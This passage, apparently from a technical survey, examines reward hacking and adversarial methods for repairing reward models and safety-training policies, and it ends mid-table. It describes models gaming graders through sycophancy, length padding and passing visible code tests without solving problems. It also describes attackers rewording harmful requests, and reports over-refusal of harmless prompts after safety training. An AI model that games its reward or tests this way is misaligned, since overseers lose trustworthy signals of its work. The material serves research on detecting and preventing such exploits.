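The validator has replaced the frozen judge as the untrained player, and each run supplies a piece of the gold reward. The critic reduces how many pieces training needs. Kenton and colleagues used a language-model judge for tasks without a validator, such as deciding whether a program will be easy to maintain. A critic can point out a flaw in these tasks too, but a judge still has to decide whether the flaw is real.

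## The case for a separate model paid to find exploits

Debate corrects a judge's verdicts one answer at a time but doesn't fix the judge's weaknesses. A developer who wants to reuse a grader has to find its weaknesses and train them out. One way to do this uses three models: a grader that is still rewarded for accuracy, a policy trained on the grader's scores, and an exploit-finder rewarded for producing answers that the grader misjudges. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover filled the exploit-finder's role on problems whose true answers were known.

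The accuracy payoff does little to penalise errors on answers that the policy rarely gives, and the exploit-finder's search shows which of those answers are worth labelling. Developers never deploy the exploit-finder, so its bad behaviour does no harm.

Suppose for a moment that developers can observe the gold reward. The obvious payoff for the exploit-finder is then

r(x, y) − gold(x, y)

With the starting scores in the three-answer example, this is −0.2 for Right, −0.1 for Partial and 0.9 for Trick. The exploit-finder produces Trick, the developers label it 0, and the grader learns to score it 0. No answer is then overrated, so the exploit-finder can no longer earn a positive reward.

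But this payoff ignores good answers that the grader underrates. Suppose the grader scores Partial 0.6, Right 0.3 and Trick 0.2, which was one of the bad equilibria of the accuracy payoff. The exploit-finder produces Trick and Trick's score falls to 0, but the policy keeps giving Partial because Right still scores only 0.3. Using the squared error as the payoff would fix this, because the error is 0.49 for Right and 0.04 for Trick. The game would then be zero-sum, since the exploit-finder's gain would equal the grader's loss, but the grader would have no reason to mark down a good answer.

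Without the gold reward, developers need a substitute for it. Four have been proposed:

| Substitute for the gold reward | Exploit-finder's payoff | What marks an answer as an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A second grader, r₂ | r₁ − λ·r₂, if r₁ is above a threshold | A high r₁ and unusually strong disagreement |
| An auditor's probability A that the answer is genuine | r + λ·log A | A higher score than a preferred answer, for different reasons |
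| Rules that compare a step with a known solution | +1 for an undetected error, 0 for a detected one, −1 for a correct step | The rules |
| The variance of several graders' predictions | The variance | Nothing during training; people judge the candidates |

The first three look only for answers that the grader rates too highly.

### Disagreement between graders

Two graders that learn from the same preferences usually agree about familiar answers but may differ on unfamiliar ones. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use this difference to attack a target grader r₁ with the help of a second grader r₂. The exploit-finder's payoff is

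- r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y) if r₁(x, y) > T(x)
- r₁(x, y) − C otherwise

T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, and C is large enough that missing the threshold is always worse than meeting it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a low r₂ counts for much more than a high r₁.

In the three-answer example, the threshold T is 0.60. Suppose λ is 10 and the second grader scores Right 0.8, Partial 0.5 and Trick 0.2. Partial falls below the threshold, Right gets a reward of −7.2 and Trick gets −1.1, so the exploit-finder produces Trick. If the second grader also scored Trick 0.9, Trick would get −8.1 and the exploit-finder would produce Right instead.

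The method keeps an answer from the exploit-finder if it meets the threshold and the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy. It then pairs that answer with one of the starting policy's better answers and, without human review, labels the exploit-finder's answer as worse. About 1,000 such pairs go into the preference data, and a new grader trains on all of it from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

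In the example where both graders overrate Trick, the filter would discard Right, so the method would add no false label, but Trick would keep its score of 0.9. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses exploits that fool every grader. It can also mislabel a rare good answer as an exploit if the second grader underrates it.

In a synthetic test of the substitute, a larger reward model supplied the gold reward. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward among the starting policy's answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the exploit-finder's answers (−0.70). Disagreement therefore predicts quality only when it is extreme, which supports using it to direct a search but not as a general penalty on the policy.

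The form of the payoff mattered. With the full method, 93% of attacks produced an answer that scored above average on the target and very low on the gold reward. The share fell to 16% with equal weights on the two graders, and to 0% with no threshold. Without the threshold, the exploit-finder could presumably earn its payoff from answers that both graders scored low.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading public reward models. In about 50 pairs of answers for each model, human judges agreed that the exploit-finder's answer was worse 100%, 83% and 79% of the time, respectively. For the second model, the language model Llama 405B agreed only 24% of the time, so a language-model judge would have been a poor source of labels there.

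Policies trained on the repaired graders kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained on ordinary graders, although in the synthetic setting their best gold reward was only slightly higher. The repaired grader's accuracy on a standard benchmark barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark would not have shown the improvement. The method used three times as much compute as ordinary training, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the exploits were too similar to each other.

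In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) also search for disagreement, but people do the labelling. Their game has two language models, a leader and a follower, and a fixed ensemble of graders. The leader answers the prompt, and the follower reads that answer and writes an alternative. Each grader predicts the probability that people would prefer the leader's answer. The follower's payoff is the variance of these predictions, and the leader's is its negative, so the game is zero-sum.

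If three graders predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.107. If all three predict 0.9, the variance is 0, even if people would prefer the alternative. Formenti and colleagues say the link between disagreement and error is only heuristic, because graders can agree on a mistake or disagree while their average is right. They count a comparison as an error only if the ensemble's average reverses a clear human preference, which they can't check during training.

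The researchers include the leader because a follower facing a fixed set of answers might learn weaknesses specific to that set. But the leader's payoff also steers it away from the comparisons they want to find. In small experiments with a synthetic source of preferences, the trained models found more comparisons with both high disagreement and a real reversal than the reference models did. People then label these comparisons, so the method concentrates human judgement where the graders are least certain.

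### An auditor that reads the grader

Retraining can repair a grader only against the exploits in its new data. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the grader frozen and train a small classifier, the Auditor, to recognise exploits from the grader's internal activations. Their exploit-finder, called the Hacker, maximises

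r(x, y) + λ · log A(x, y) − β · KL

where A is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine. The logarithm is 0 when the Auditor is certain that the answer is genuine and becomes very negative as A approaches 0. The Hacker therefore needs answers that score high and also look genuine. Once the two have trained against each other, developers freeze the Auditor and train the policy on a gated reward:

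r(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

On a balanced test of 1,000 high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, and exploits 0.21. With these values and γ = 2, the starting scores in the three-answer example become 0.63 for Right, 0.40 for Partial and 0.04 for Trick, so the policy gives Right. Multiplying works as a penalty only if scores are positive, because it would move a negative score up towards 0.

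The Auditor's examples of genuine answers are the preferred answers in the original preference data, which Beigi and colleagues check against each task's own measure of quality. For exploits, they rank the Hacker's answers by

S = (1 − C) · G

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C is high if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does, inside the grader's representation. A high S therefore means an answer beat the preferred one for unusual reasons. An original answer that really is better than the preferred one could also have a high S.

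Beigi and colleagues tested how much this formula contributes by comparing several ways of choosing exploits. They measured the Auditor by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit. AUC was 0.74 when every Hacker answer counted as an exploit, 0.78 with G alone and 0.82 with the full formula. Labels verified with the task's own measure gave 0.80, so gaps this small probably mean little. The paper also reports error rates of 4% to 9%, which are too low for an AUC of 0.82 on the same answers, so the two figures must come from different tests.

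They then trained policies in several ways and measured three kinds of reward hacking. Sycophancy is giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, length bias is writing longer answers because the grader scores them higher, and code gaming is passing visible tests without solving the problem. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with length bias measured as average answer length in tokens.

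| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Answer length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Frozen grader alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Grader retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Grader gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

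The last two rows use the same Hacker, so the difference comes from how developers use its answers. Gating was better on all four measures. The experiment is also close to the test of freezing a grader and training a fresh policy on it, because the policy took no part in the Auditor's training. The combined grader did well on sycophancy, but the policy still gamed the code tests almost five times as often as the starting policy. It also solved more problems honestly, with 38.4% passing hidden tests, up from 31.6% before training.

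One ablation directly supports giving the Hacker a separate reward. When it received the same gated reward as the policy, the share of its answers that were verified exploits fell from 71% to 44%, and the policy's final hacking rate rose from 36.4% to 39.8%. Beigi and colleagues explain that good answers also earn a high gated reward, which draws the Hacker towards writing those instead.

An Auditor trained on sycophancy could recognise exploits of the grader's preference for long answers, and one trained on those length exploits could recognise sycophancy, but neither transferred well to code gaming. Beigi and colleagues also concede that the Auditor may miss exploits that arise from flaws in the preference data, since an answer that copies a mistake in people's preferences differs from the rejected answer in the expected direction.

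### Errors that rules can confirm

For mathematics, developers can replace these estimates with a check against a worked solution. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a grader that judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Their exploit-finder, the generator, tries to turn a correct step into a wrong one that the grader accepts.

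| Generator's step | Grader's verdict | Generator's payoff | Grader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator and the grader have opposed interests when the step is wrong. When it is correct, the generator gets −1 whatever the grader decides, so the game is general-sum. The generator always does better by writing a wrong step, so a grader that saw only the generator's steps could earn +1 every time by rejecting everything. To prevent this, Juneja and colleagues take half of the grader's training examples from the worked solutions and half from current and earlier generators.

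The label comes from a set of rules, which check that the altered step is close to the original but not a copy, then test whether the two are algebraically equivalent, give the same numbers and use consistent units. The rules need a worked solution for every training problem, and they may label a valid step as wrong because it uses a different method from the reference solution.

The generator's errors became subtler during training. One problem was to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll of a die whose numbers change after the first roll. Early on, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it worked out both cases correctly, 2/6 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, but took their plain average, 1/4. An odd first roll has a probability of only 1/3, so the correct answer is 2/9.

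Juneja and colleagues tested the grader by using it to screen each step that a separate solver proposed. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier step grader, across four solvers and five mathematics benchmarks, but the individual accuracies in the same table average to a gain of only about 2.3 points. On the benchmark that matches the training data, the adversarial grader never beat the earlier one, so all the gain came from the other benchmarks.

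The finished grader also worked well as a reward. Training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy with it raised accuracy on the matching benchmark from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the reward checked only the final answer. The policy improved on all five benchmarks, so the grader passed the weak test in this run. A stronger policy or longer training might still find exploits.

The grader accepted some incorrect solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using the alternating series test on a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator couldn't produce convincing errors of this kind. Enlarging the generator to 13 billion parameters improved results more than enlarging the grader did, which fits this explanation.

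### The gibberish problem

None of these three repair methods gives the exploit-finder exactly the negative of its opponent's payoff. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that such zero-sum payoffs can make the task too easy. Their game, AdvGame, tests the policy instead of the grader. An attacker must reword a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning, and a defender, the model that developers will deploy, responds. The defender should help with harmless requests and redirect harmful ones to safe information. A fixed judge compares pairs of responses.

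The following payoffs, invented for illustration, show the problem for a harmful request.

| Defender's response | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe redirection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero-sum attacker gets the same reward for causing gibberish as for getting harmful help. If gibberish is easier to cause, the attacker has no reason to look for anything else, and the defender gets little practice against realistic attacks. Paulus and colleagues therefore give the attacker the defender's two goals, swapped. The attacker is rewarded for the quality of the help on harmful requests and the quality of the redirection on harmless ones, so neither player is rewarded for gibberish.

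A defender that played perfectly would not produce gibberish for any request, so a zero-sum attacker would gain nothing by trying to elicit it. Paulus and colleagues argue that training with the zero-sum payoff won't get close to that equilibrium, but they don't measure how often a zero-sum attacker ends up eliciting gibberish. The nearest evidence is a test by Bukharin and colleagues. They removed the threshold, so the exploit-finder's payoff no longer required a high score from the target, and the exploit-finder's success rate fell to 0%.

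Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one model plays both roles in a zero-sum game. The table gives the share of harmful prompts from three public test sets that led to harmful responses from Qwen2.5 7B.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
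| AdvGame, scoring responses singly with a different training algorithm | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Full AdvGame, attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Full AdvGame, scoring responses singly | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Full AdvGame, no averaging of model weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The full method is much safer than Self-RedTeam, but no row of the table changes only the payoff. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and the third-row version, which also uses separate models for the two roles. Paulus and colleagues consider this separation important because a model that can write attacks on request is already unsafe to deploy. The third-row version's improvement over Self-RedTeam is large on WildJailbreak and small on the other two sets.

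The remaining rows suggest that most of the gain came from something other than the swapped payoff. AdvGame still had that payoff when it was run without averaging, which generates training data from a slowly changing copy of each model, but it did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three sets. Scoring responses one at a time instead of in pairs also removed much of the benefit. An attacker that learned only the required format gave nearly the same result on HarmBench, but a clearly worse one on WildJailbreak.

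With Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame did better than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench (7.4% against 14.9%, where lower is better) but worse on DAN (42.0% against 32.3%). Both methods also made the model refuse many harmless requests. It complied with 98.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts before training, 72.8% after Self-RedTeam and 69.9% after AdvGame. The swapped payoff rewards the attacker for causing such refusals, which should train the defender to avoid them, but evidently it didn't here.

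### What the theorems cover

Several of these papers prove that their game has an equilibrium or that training converges to it, and all the convergence and uniqueness results depend on penalties for moving away from a reference policy. Juneja and colleagues give a proof that, with such penalties, an algorithm that uses the previous step's gradient as well as the current one converges at a linear rate to a unique Nash equilibrium. Their proof has a gap where they infer that the whole game is strongly monotone from the fact that the penalty gives each player a single best response to any fixed opponent. Strongly monotone roughly means that the players' combined learning steps always lead back towards the equilibrium.

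In a zero-sum game, any positive penalty guarantees a unique equilibrium, because the effects of each player's choices on the other cancel out. In a general-sum game, these effects may not cancel. For example, if two players both gain from choosing the same one of two options, a mild penalty can leave several equilibria, even though each player has a unique best response to the other's strategy. To guarantee a single equilibrium, the penalty then has to be strong enough to outweigh the players' interaction. The proof avoids this problem by assuming strong monotonicity.

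The theorem's payoffs also cover only the steps that the generator writes and leave out the correct steps that make up half of the training data. Before the penalties are added, that game has an equilibrium in which the generator always writes a wrong step and the grader rejects everything. Juneja and colleagues don't claim that their networks reach equilibrium, and a developer wouldn't want them to reach this one.

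Paulus and colleagues' proof that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium finds the defender's best response to each reworded request separately. It assumes the defender knows whether the original request was harmful, but the real defender sees only the attacker's wording. A defender with that knowledge could never mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, so the proof leaves out the uncertainty that the attacker exploits.

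Formenti and colleagues' game is zero-sum, so it avoids the problem with monotonicity. They prove that it has a unique equilibrium when both players have a penalty, and that their algorithm converges to it if a table stores every probability. A neural network doesn't meet that condition. In equilibrium, the follower gives each alternative a probability proportional to

reference probability · exp(variance / τ)

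where τ is the strength of the follower's penalty. The variance of a set of probabilities can't exceed 0.25, so at τ = 0.05 the follower can make an alternative at most about 150 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. An exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts would still appear at most about once in 7,000. A weaker penalty allows a wider search, but with no penalty the theorem guarantees only that an equilibrium exists, and not that there is just one.

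## Paying the grader for the policy's results, and who moves first

The payoffs examined so far depend on whether the grader's scores are low, whether they are accurate, or whether another model can find an answer that the grader scores too highly. But a developer cares about scores only because they shape the policy. On this view, the grader's payoff should be the gold reward that the policy earns after training on the grader's scores. Whoever sets the scores must then predict how the policy will respond, so the reward designer moves first, as the leader of a Stackelberg game. Researchers call this bilevel optimisation, because the policy's training problem is nested inside the designer's.

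In the three-answer example, suppose the grader scores Right 0.3, Partial 0.2 and Trick 0. The table compares these scores with the starting ones. The error is the squared difference between a score and the gold reward, averaged over the reference policy's answers.

| Scores for Right, Partial, Trick | Average squared error | Policy's best response | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.10 | Trick | 0 |
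| 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.21 | Right | 1 |

The low scores have about twice the error of the starting scores, but no policy can exploit them. The starting scores are close to the gold rewards on 90% of the reference policy's answers, but training moves the policy toward the other 10%. Given the choice, a grader with an accuracy payoff would pick the starting scores, and a grader with an outcome payoff would pick the low ones.

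Without a KL penalty, only the order of the scores matters here, so 0.03, 0.02 and 0 would work equally well. With the penalty, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because training trades off a higher score against staying close to the reference policy.

### Why the best reward can differ from the user's own

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the designer's problem under a KL penalty. The designer moves first and has a model of the user's utility (how much the user values each answer), but may give the policy any other reward. The policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(score/β), as before.

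In their example, the reference policy gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If β is 1 and the designer uses these values as rewards, the policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, and the user's average utility is 1.23. If the designer sets the rewards to 0 and 3 instead, the neutral answer's share rises to 69% and the average utility to 1.69. The exaggerated rewards serve the user better because they offset the reference policy's bias toward the slanted answer.

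With only two answers, though, this is the same as weakening the penalty. Tripling the gap between the rewards has the same effect as cutting β to a third. With three or more answers, the shape of the reward matters too. Suppose β is 1 in the three-answer example and every score must lie between 0 and 1.

| Scores for Right, Partial, Trick | Probability of Right | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 20% | 0.62 |
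| 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 22% | 0.64 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 (the gold rewards) | 28% | 0.68 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 40% | 0.72 |

The best scores put Partial level with Trick, although Partial is worth 0.6. To see why, consider the effect of raising one answer's score slightly. The policy's average gold reward changes in proportion to

π(y) · (gold(y) − average gold reward)

Raising an answer's score therefore helps only if the answer is better than the policy's current average. Partial is worth less than 0.72, so any reward for it lowers the probability of Right.

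Wang and colleagues turn this into a general rule. The best reward gives the maximum score, B, to every answer whose utility is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold must equal the average utility of the policy that results. They prove that exactly one threshold meets this condition for each prompt, and a simple search can find it from sampled answers. Rewarding only the best answer can do worse. In an example with five answers, it gives an average utility of 1.06, against 1.39 for their method, because the reference policy almost never gives the best answer.

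If the leader's utility is the gold reward, a frozen threshold reward also passes the weak test from the first section. The designer could have left the policy at the reference by scoring every answer equally, so the best attainable average is at least the reference policy's average. The threshold equals the best attainable average, so every answer with the maximum score is worth at least the reference policy's average. The reward can still fail the strong test, since a new policy may choose any answer above the threshold.

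The rule does not protect the designer from a mistaken utility model. The shaped reward never ranks an answer above one to which the model assigns higher utility, so if the model ranks Trick first, Trick gets the full reward. The next section discusses whether a designer can have a trustworthy utility model.

### Why the designer's reward needs a limit

If the leader's utility were certain to be the gold reward, the designer could raise the best answer's score without limit, and the policy would always give that answer. Wang and colleagues impose the maximum B because pushing a language model far from its starting behaviour can produce high-scoring but poor or incoherent text.

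They tested this on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, using ARGS, which adds a reward model's score to the probability of each candidate token. As they increased the weight on an uncapped reward, the average score rose, but GPT-4 judged less than 40% of the answers to be at least as good as the unguided model's. Capping each token's reward at 2 prevented the decline but lowered the reward model's score.

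They also prove that the KL divergence from the starting model is at most T · B/β, where T is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. This bound is very loose. With β = 1, 128 tokens and B = 12, a value they selected in one experiment, it is 1,536, and any single token can become about 160,000 times as likely. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof that the cap is useful in practice.

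In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues used public reward models as the user's utility and prompts from HH-RLHF and SHP. They replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve so that small errors near it would not flip a score from 0 to B. Besides ARGS, they used controlled decoding, in which a separate network predicts the final reward from a partial answer. The table gives the average score from the same reward model that guided the answers.

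| Model, prompts and method | No guidance | User's reward | Min-max rescaling | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.40 |
| Qwen3, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
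| Llama 3, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 |

The shaped reward had the highest average in all six settings, and the position of the threshold seems to matter. With controlled decoding on SHP, the full method gave 3.37, compared with 3.18 for setting the threshold at the average of the sampled rewards and 2.96 for simply capping the user's reward.

These figures show that the method raises the utility it is designed to raise, which is weak evidence about the gold reward. GPT-4 rated the shaped answers as better than or equal to those guided by the unshaped reward in 67% of comparisons on average. But because ties count as successes, two identical methods would score well above 50%.

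A better check used one reward model to guide the answers and another to score them. The shaped reward still beat the user's own reward in all three pairings, by 0.20, 0.31 and 0.06. In the pairing with the smallest gain, the two models ranked pairs of answers in opposite orders 40% of the time and agreed on the best of ten answers for only 20% of prompts. "The user's utility" in these experiments therefore depends a good deal on which reward model represents the user.

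Wang and colleagues steer a fixed model while it writes and leave training a policy on the shaped reward for future work. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit that reward over thousands of updates.

### When the order of moves matters

Wang's designer commits to a reward and the policy responds, whereas in the max-min method of Liu and colleagues the policy commits first and the adversarial grader responds. Whether the order matters depends on the payoffs.

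Write f(π, r) for the policy's payoff when it plays π and the grader plays r. In a zero-sum game the grader's payoff is −f. Moving second can never hurt in such a game, so

max over π of min over r of f(π, r) ≤ min over r of max over π of f(π, r)

The policy commits first on the left and the grader commits first on the right. The minimax theorem states that the two sides are equal under these conditions:

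- each player's set of strategies is convex, meaning that any blend of two strategies is also available
- each set is closed and bounded
- f is continuous, concave in π and convex in r

John von Neumann proved the original version in 1928 for games in which the players may randomise over finitely many choices. Randomising supplies the blends that the first condition requires.

The blends matter in the earlier example with two answers, where the evidence can't settle which one is worth 1 and which is worth 0. If neither player can randomise, the grader picks the reward function that gives the policy 0 when the policy commits first, and the policy picks the answer that earns 1 when the grader commits first. If both can randomise, the policy gets 0.5 in either order.

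This result still holds with a KL penalty, because subtracting the penalty keeps f concave in the policy's answer probabilities. Liu and colleagues' set of rewards isn't convex, but letting the grader draw at random from the set restores convexity. Neural networks are a bigger problem because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. So f isn't generally concave or convex in the weights, and training in a different order can lead to a different outcome.

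The theorem covers only zero-sum games and their constant-sum equivalents. In a general-sum game, the outcome can depend on who moves first even when the players can use any blend. The next table gives the result for three possible payoffs in the earlier game, where the grader chooses between the starting scores and the stricter ones (0.7, 0.5 and 0.4).

| Grader's payoff | Grader commits first | Policy commits first |
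|---|---|---|
| Minus the policy's score | Right, stricter scores | Right, stricter scores |
| Accuracy | Right, stricter scores | Right, starting scores |
| Gold reward of the policy's answer | Right, stricter scores | Anything from Right to Trick |

The bottom row shows a weakness of the outcome payoff. Once the policy has committed to an answer, the gold reward is settled, so the grader is indifferent between its two sets of scores. If it keeps the starting scores, the policy does best by committing to Trick. Cai and colleagues point out that the usual formula for a Stackelberg equilibrium assumes a particular choice among the follower's best responses, and here the result depends entirely on that choice. An outcome payoff therefore gives the grader a reason to choose good scores only if the grader leads.

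### A policy that ignores the next refit

Many developers retrain the grader on the policy's latest answers, a process called iterative RLHF. Gauthier and colleagues model the policy as the leader, which commits to its behaviour first. People or an oracle then label the resulting answers, and the grader fits those labels as accurately as it can. A policy that accounted for this would choose its answers partly for their effect on the next grader.

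Standard training ignores that effect. At each step, it improves the policy's score under the current grader as if the grader would never change. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains more generally that a learner can treat the other players as part of a fixed environment while their behavior stays the same, but not while they are learning too.

Gauthier and colleagues calculate what the standard method leaves out. They differentiate the policy's objective, including the way the refitted grader depends on the policy, and find that a policy with foresight would maximise

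r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

The added part is the parameter-steering term. I(x, y) is the influence of an answer, meaning how the grader's parameters would shift if that answer counted slightly more in its training data. The vector ḡ is the direction of shift that would raise the policy's average score fastest. Their inner product measures how much producing more of an answer would raise or lower the policy's average score by changing the grader at its next refit.

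Suppose that the labels are gold rewards, and that the grader minimises squared error and can add a constant to all its scores. After refitting, its average score on the policy's answers must equal their average gold reward, because otherwise changing the constant would reduce the error. A policy that anticipates the refit therefore maximises the gold reward itself, however crude the grader is in other ways.

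This argument doesn't carry over directly to preference pairs, which leave the constant undetermined, or to a grader with a penalty on its parameters. Foresight can also reward manipulation outside the simple case. Gauthier and colleagues note that the steering term rewards answers that push the grader towards overrating them.

### Alignment collapse in a toy problem

They use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of ordinary, short-sighted training. The policy exploits the grader's errors, the grader is retrained on a narrow set of exploitative answers, and training drifts away from what people want. Retraining may correct the scores for one overrated kind of answer, but by then the policy has moved to another kind whose scores are unreliable.

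In their simplest simulation, the policy outputs a list of 50 numbers, only three of which are meant to carry useful signal. True utility peaks at 10 when those three all equal 2 and the rest are 0. The grader can learn only a weighted sum of the numbers, so it can't represent a peak. A small penalty on large outputs stands in for the KL penalty.

A calculation with the paper's constants illustrates the difference. It covers only outputs on the straight line from zero through the ideal output, which is 3.46 from zero, and leaves out the slight decay that the simulation applies to the grader's weights.

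| Policy | Distance from zero | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal output | 3.46 | 10 |
| Maximises the current score, with the grader refitted each time | 4.99 | 4.98 |
| Anticipates the refit | 3.35 | 9.96 |
| New policy trained on the frozen grader from the row above | 14.9 | about 0 |

The refitted grader scores the policy's current output correctly, but its weighted sum keeps rising beyond that output. A short-sighted policy therefore goes past the peak until the penalty for a larger output stops it. The policy with foresight accounts for the drop in score after the refit and stays near the peak.

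The bottom row helps show whether the reward can be exploited. Foresight corrects the policy only while the policy keeps using it, and it leaves the grader as crude as before. A new policy trained on the frozen grader therefore overshoots by a wide margin.

In the full simulation, the grader's starting weights include random noise. Over 300 rounds, the short-sighted policy relied increasingly on the 47 irrelevant numbers, and its true utility fell while its score stayed high. The corrected policy stayed close to the ideal output.

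### Foresighted policy optimisation

The correction is called foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). The exact steering term requires the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives with a row for every parameter of the grader, which is impractical for a large model. Gauthier and colleagues drop the matrix and ask a narrower question: if the grader trained on this answer, how would the answer's own score change? With squared error, the correction becomes

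−γ · (r(x, y) − gold(x, y)) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

where γ sets its strength and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the grader's parameters. The correction lowers overrated answers and raises underrated ones, so it can't reward an answer for pushing its own score too high.

In the three-answer example, suppose the grader stores a separate score for each answer, so the squared gradient is 1. At γ = 0.5 the starting scores become 0.9 for Right, 0.55 for Partial and 0.45 for Trick, and any γ above about 0.09 puts Right first. At γ = 1 the corrected scores equal the gold rewards. This version of FPO therefore works by adding the gold reward to the policy's objective, which limits what we can conclude from its successes.

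A second version, called lookahead, scores an answer without using the gold reward. It compares the grader's score for the answer before and after the latest refit. If the score fell, the grader was probably overrating the answer, and the correction lowers the score further. The grader still trains on true labels.

The researchers tested the gold-reward version with a small neural network as the grader and a policy that outputs ten numbers. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy at first moved towards the best output and then drifted away, while FPO converged to it, and the pattern held across five random seeds. Two ordinary remedies also worked:

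- A larger grader, with layers of 256 units instead of 32, largely removed the collapse.
- Keeping every past answer in the training data brought the standard method close to the best output, whereas keeping the latest 500 answers instead of one did not consistently help.

The benefit of a larger grader fits the theory. If the grader can match the labels exactly on the policy's answers, it has no error there for the policy to steer, so the steering term is zero. A developer might therefore try a bigger grader and a complete record of past answers before adding a new term to the objective.

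The theory assumes that the grader's loss is strongly convex, which ensures a single best fit. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points in the neural-network run, and it failed at all of them. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one that used the full matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction.

### The language-model experiment

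In the language-model experiment, they used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and a smaller pretrained reward model as the grader, training only the grader's final layer. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt. The standard method trained the policy on the answer with the highest score, while FPO trained it on the one with the highest corrected score. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

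| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true labels against the standard method | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO against the standard method | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| FPO with true labels against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 |

FPO with true labels won 63% of its non-tied comparisons. Lookahead won 55%, but almost half of its comparisons were ties. Its reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. All the p-values also account only for random variation across questions, not across training runs, although the researchers trained each version once, with one random seed.

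The "true" labels came from a frozen copy of the same Llama model that the policy started from, and an answer's utility was higher the more probable its text was under that copy. The gold reward in effect measured how closely an answer resembled the starting model's own writing. The correction may therefore have worked partly as another penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The comparison leaves out the untrained policy, so it can't show whether FPO improved the model or only reduced the damage from training.

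Some of the wins may also have come from caution, because the judge was instructed to punish confident falsehoods. The version with true labels declined to say whether common vaccines permanently modify a person's DNA, a question that both other versions answered correctly. It also failed to name the United Arab Emirates from an easy description. All three policies scored about 49% on a broad multiple-choice test, so the correction did no obvious harm to general knowledge.

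### Who leads in practice

The two analyses disagree about which player leads because they describe different training schedules. The player that changes slowly in effect commits to its strategy, since the other has time to adapt to it.

| Leader | Who models it this way | What the training schedule must allow |
|---|---|---|
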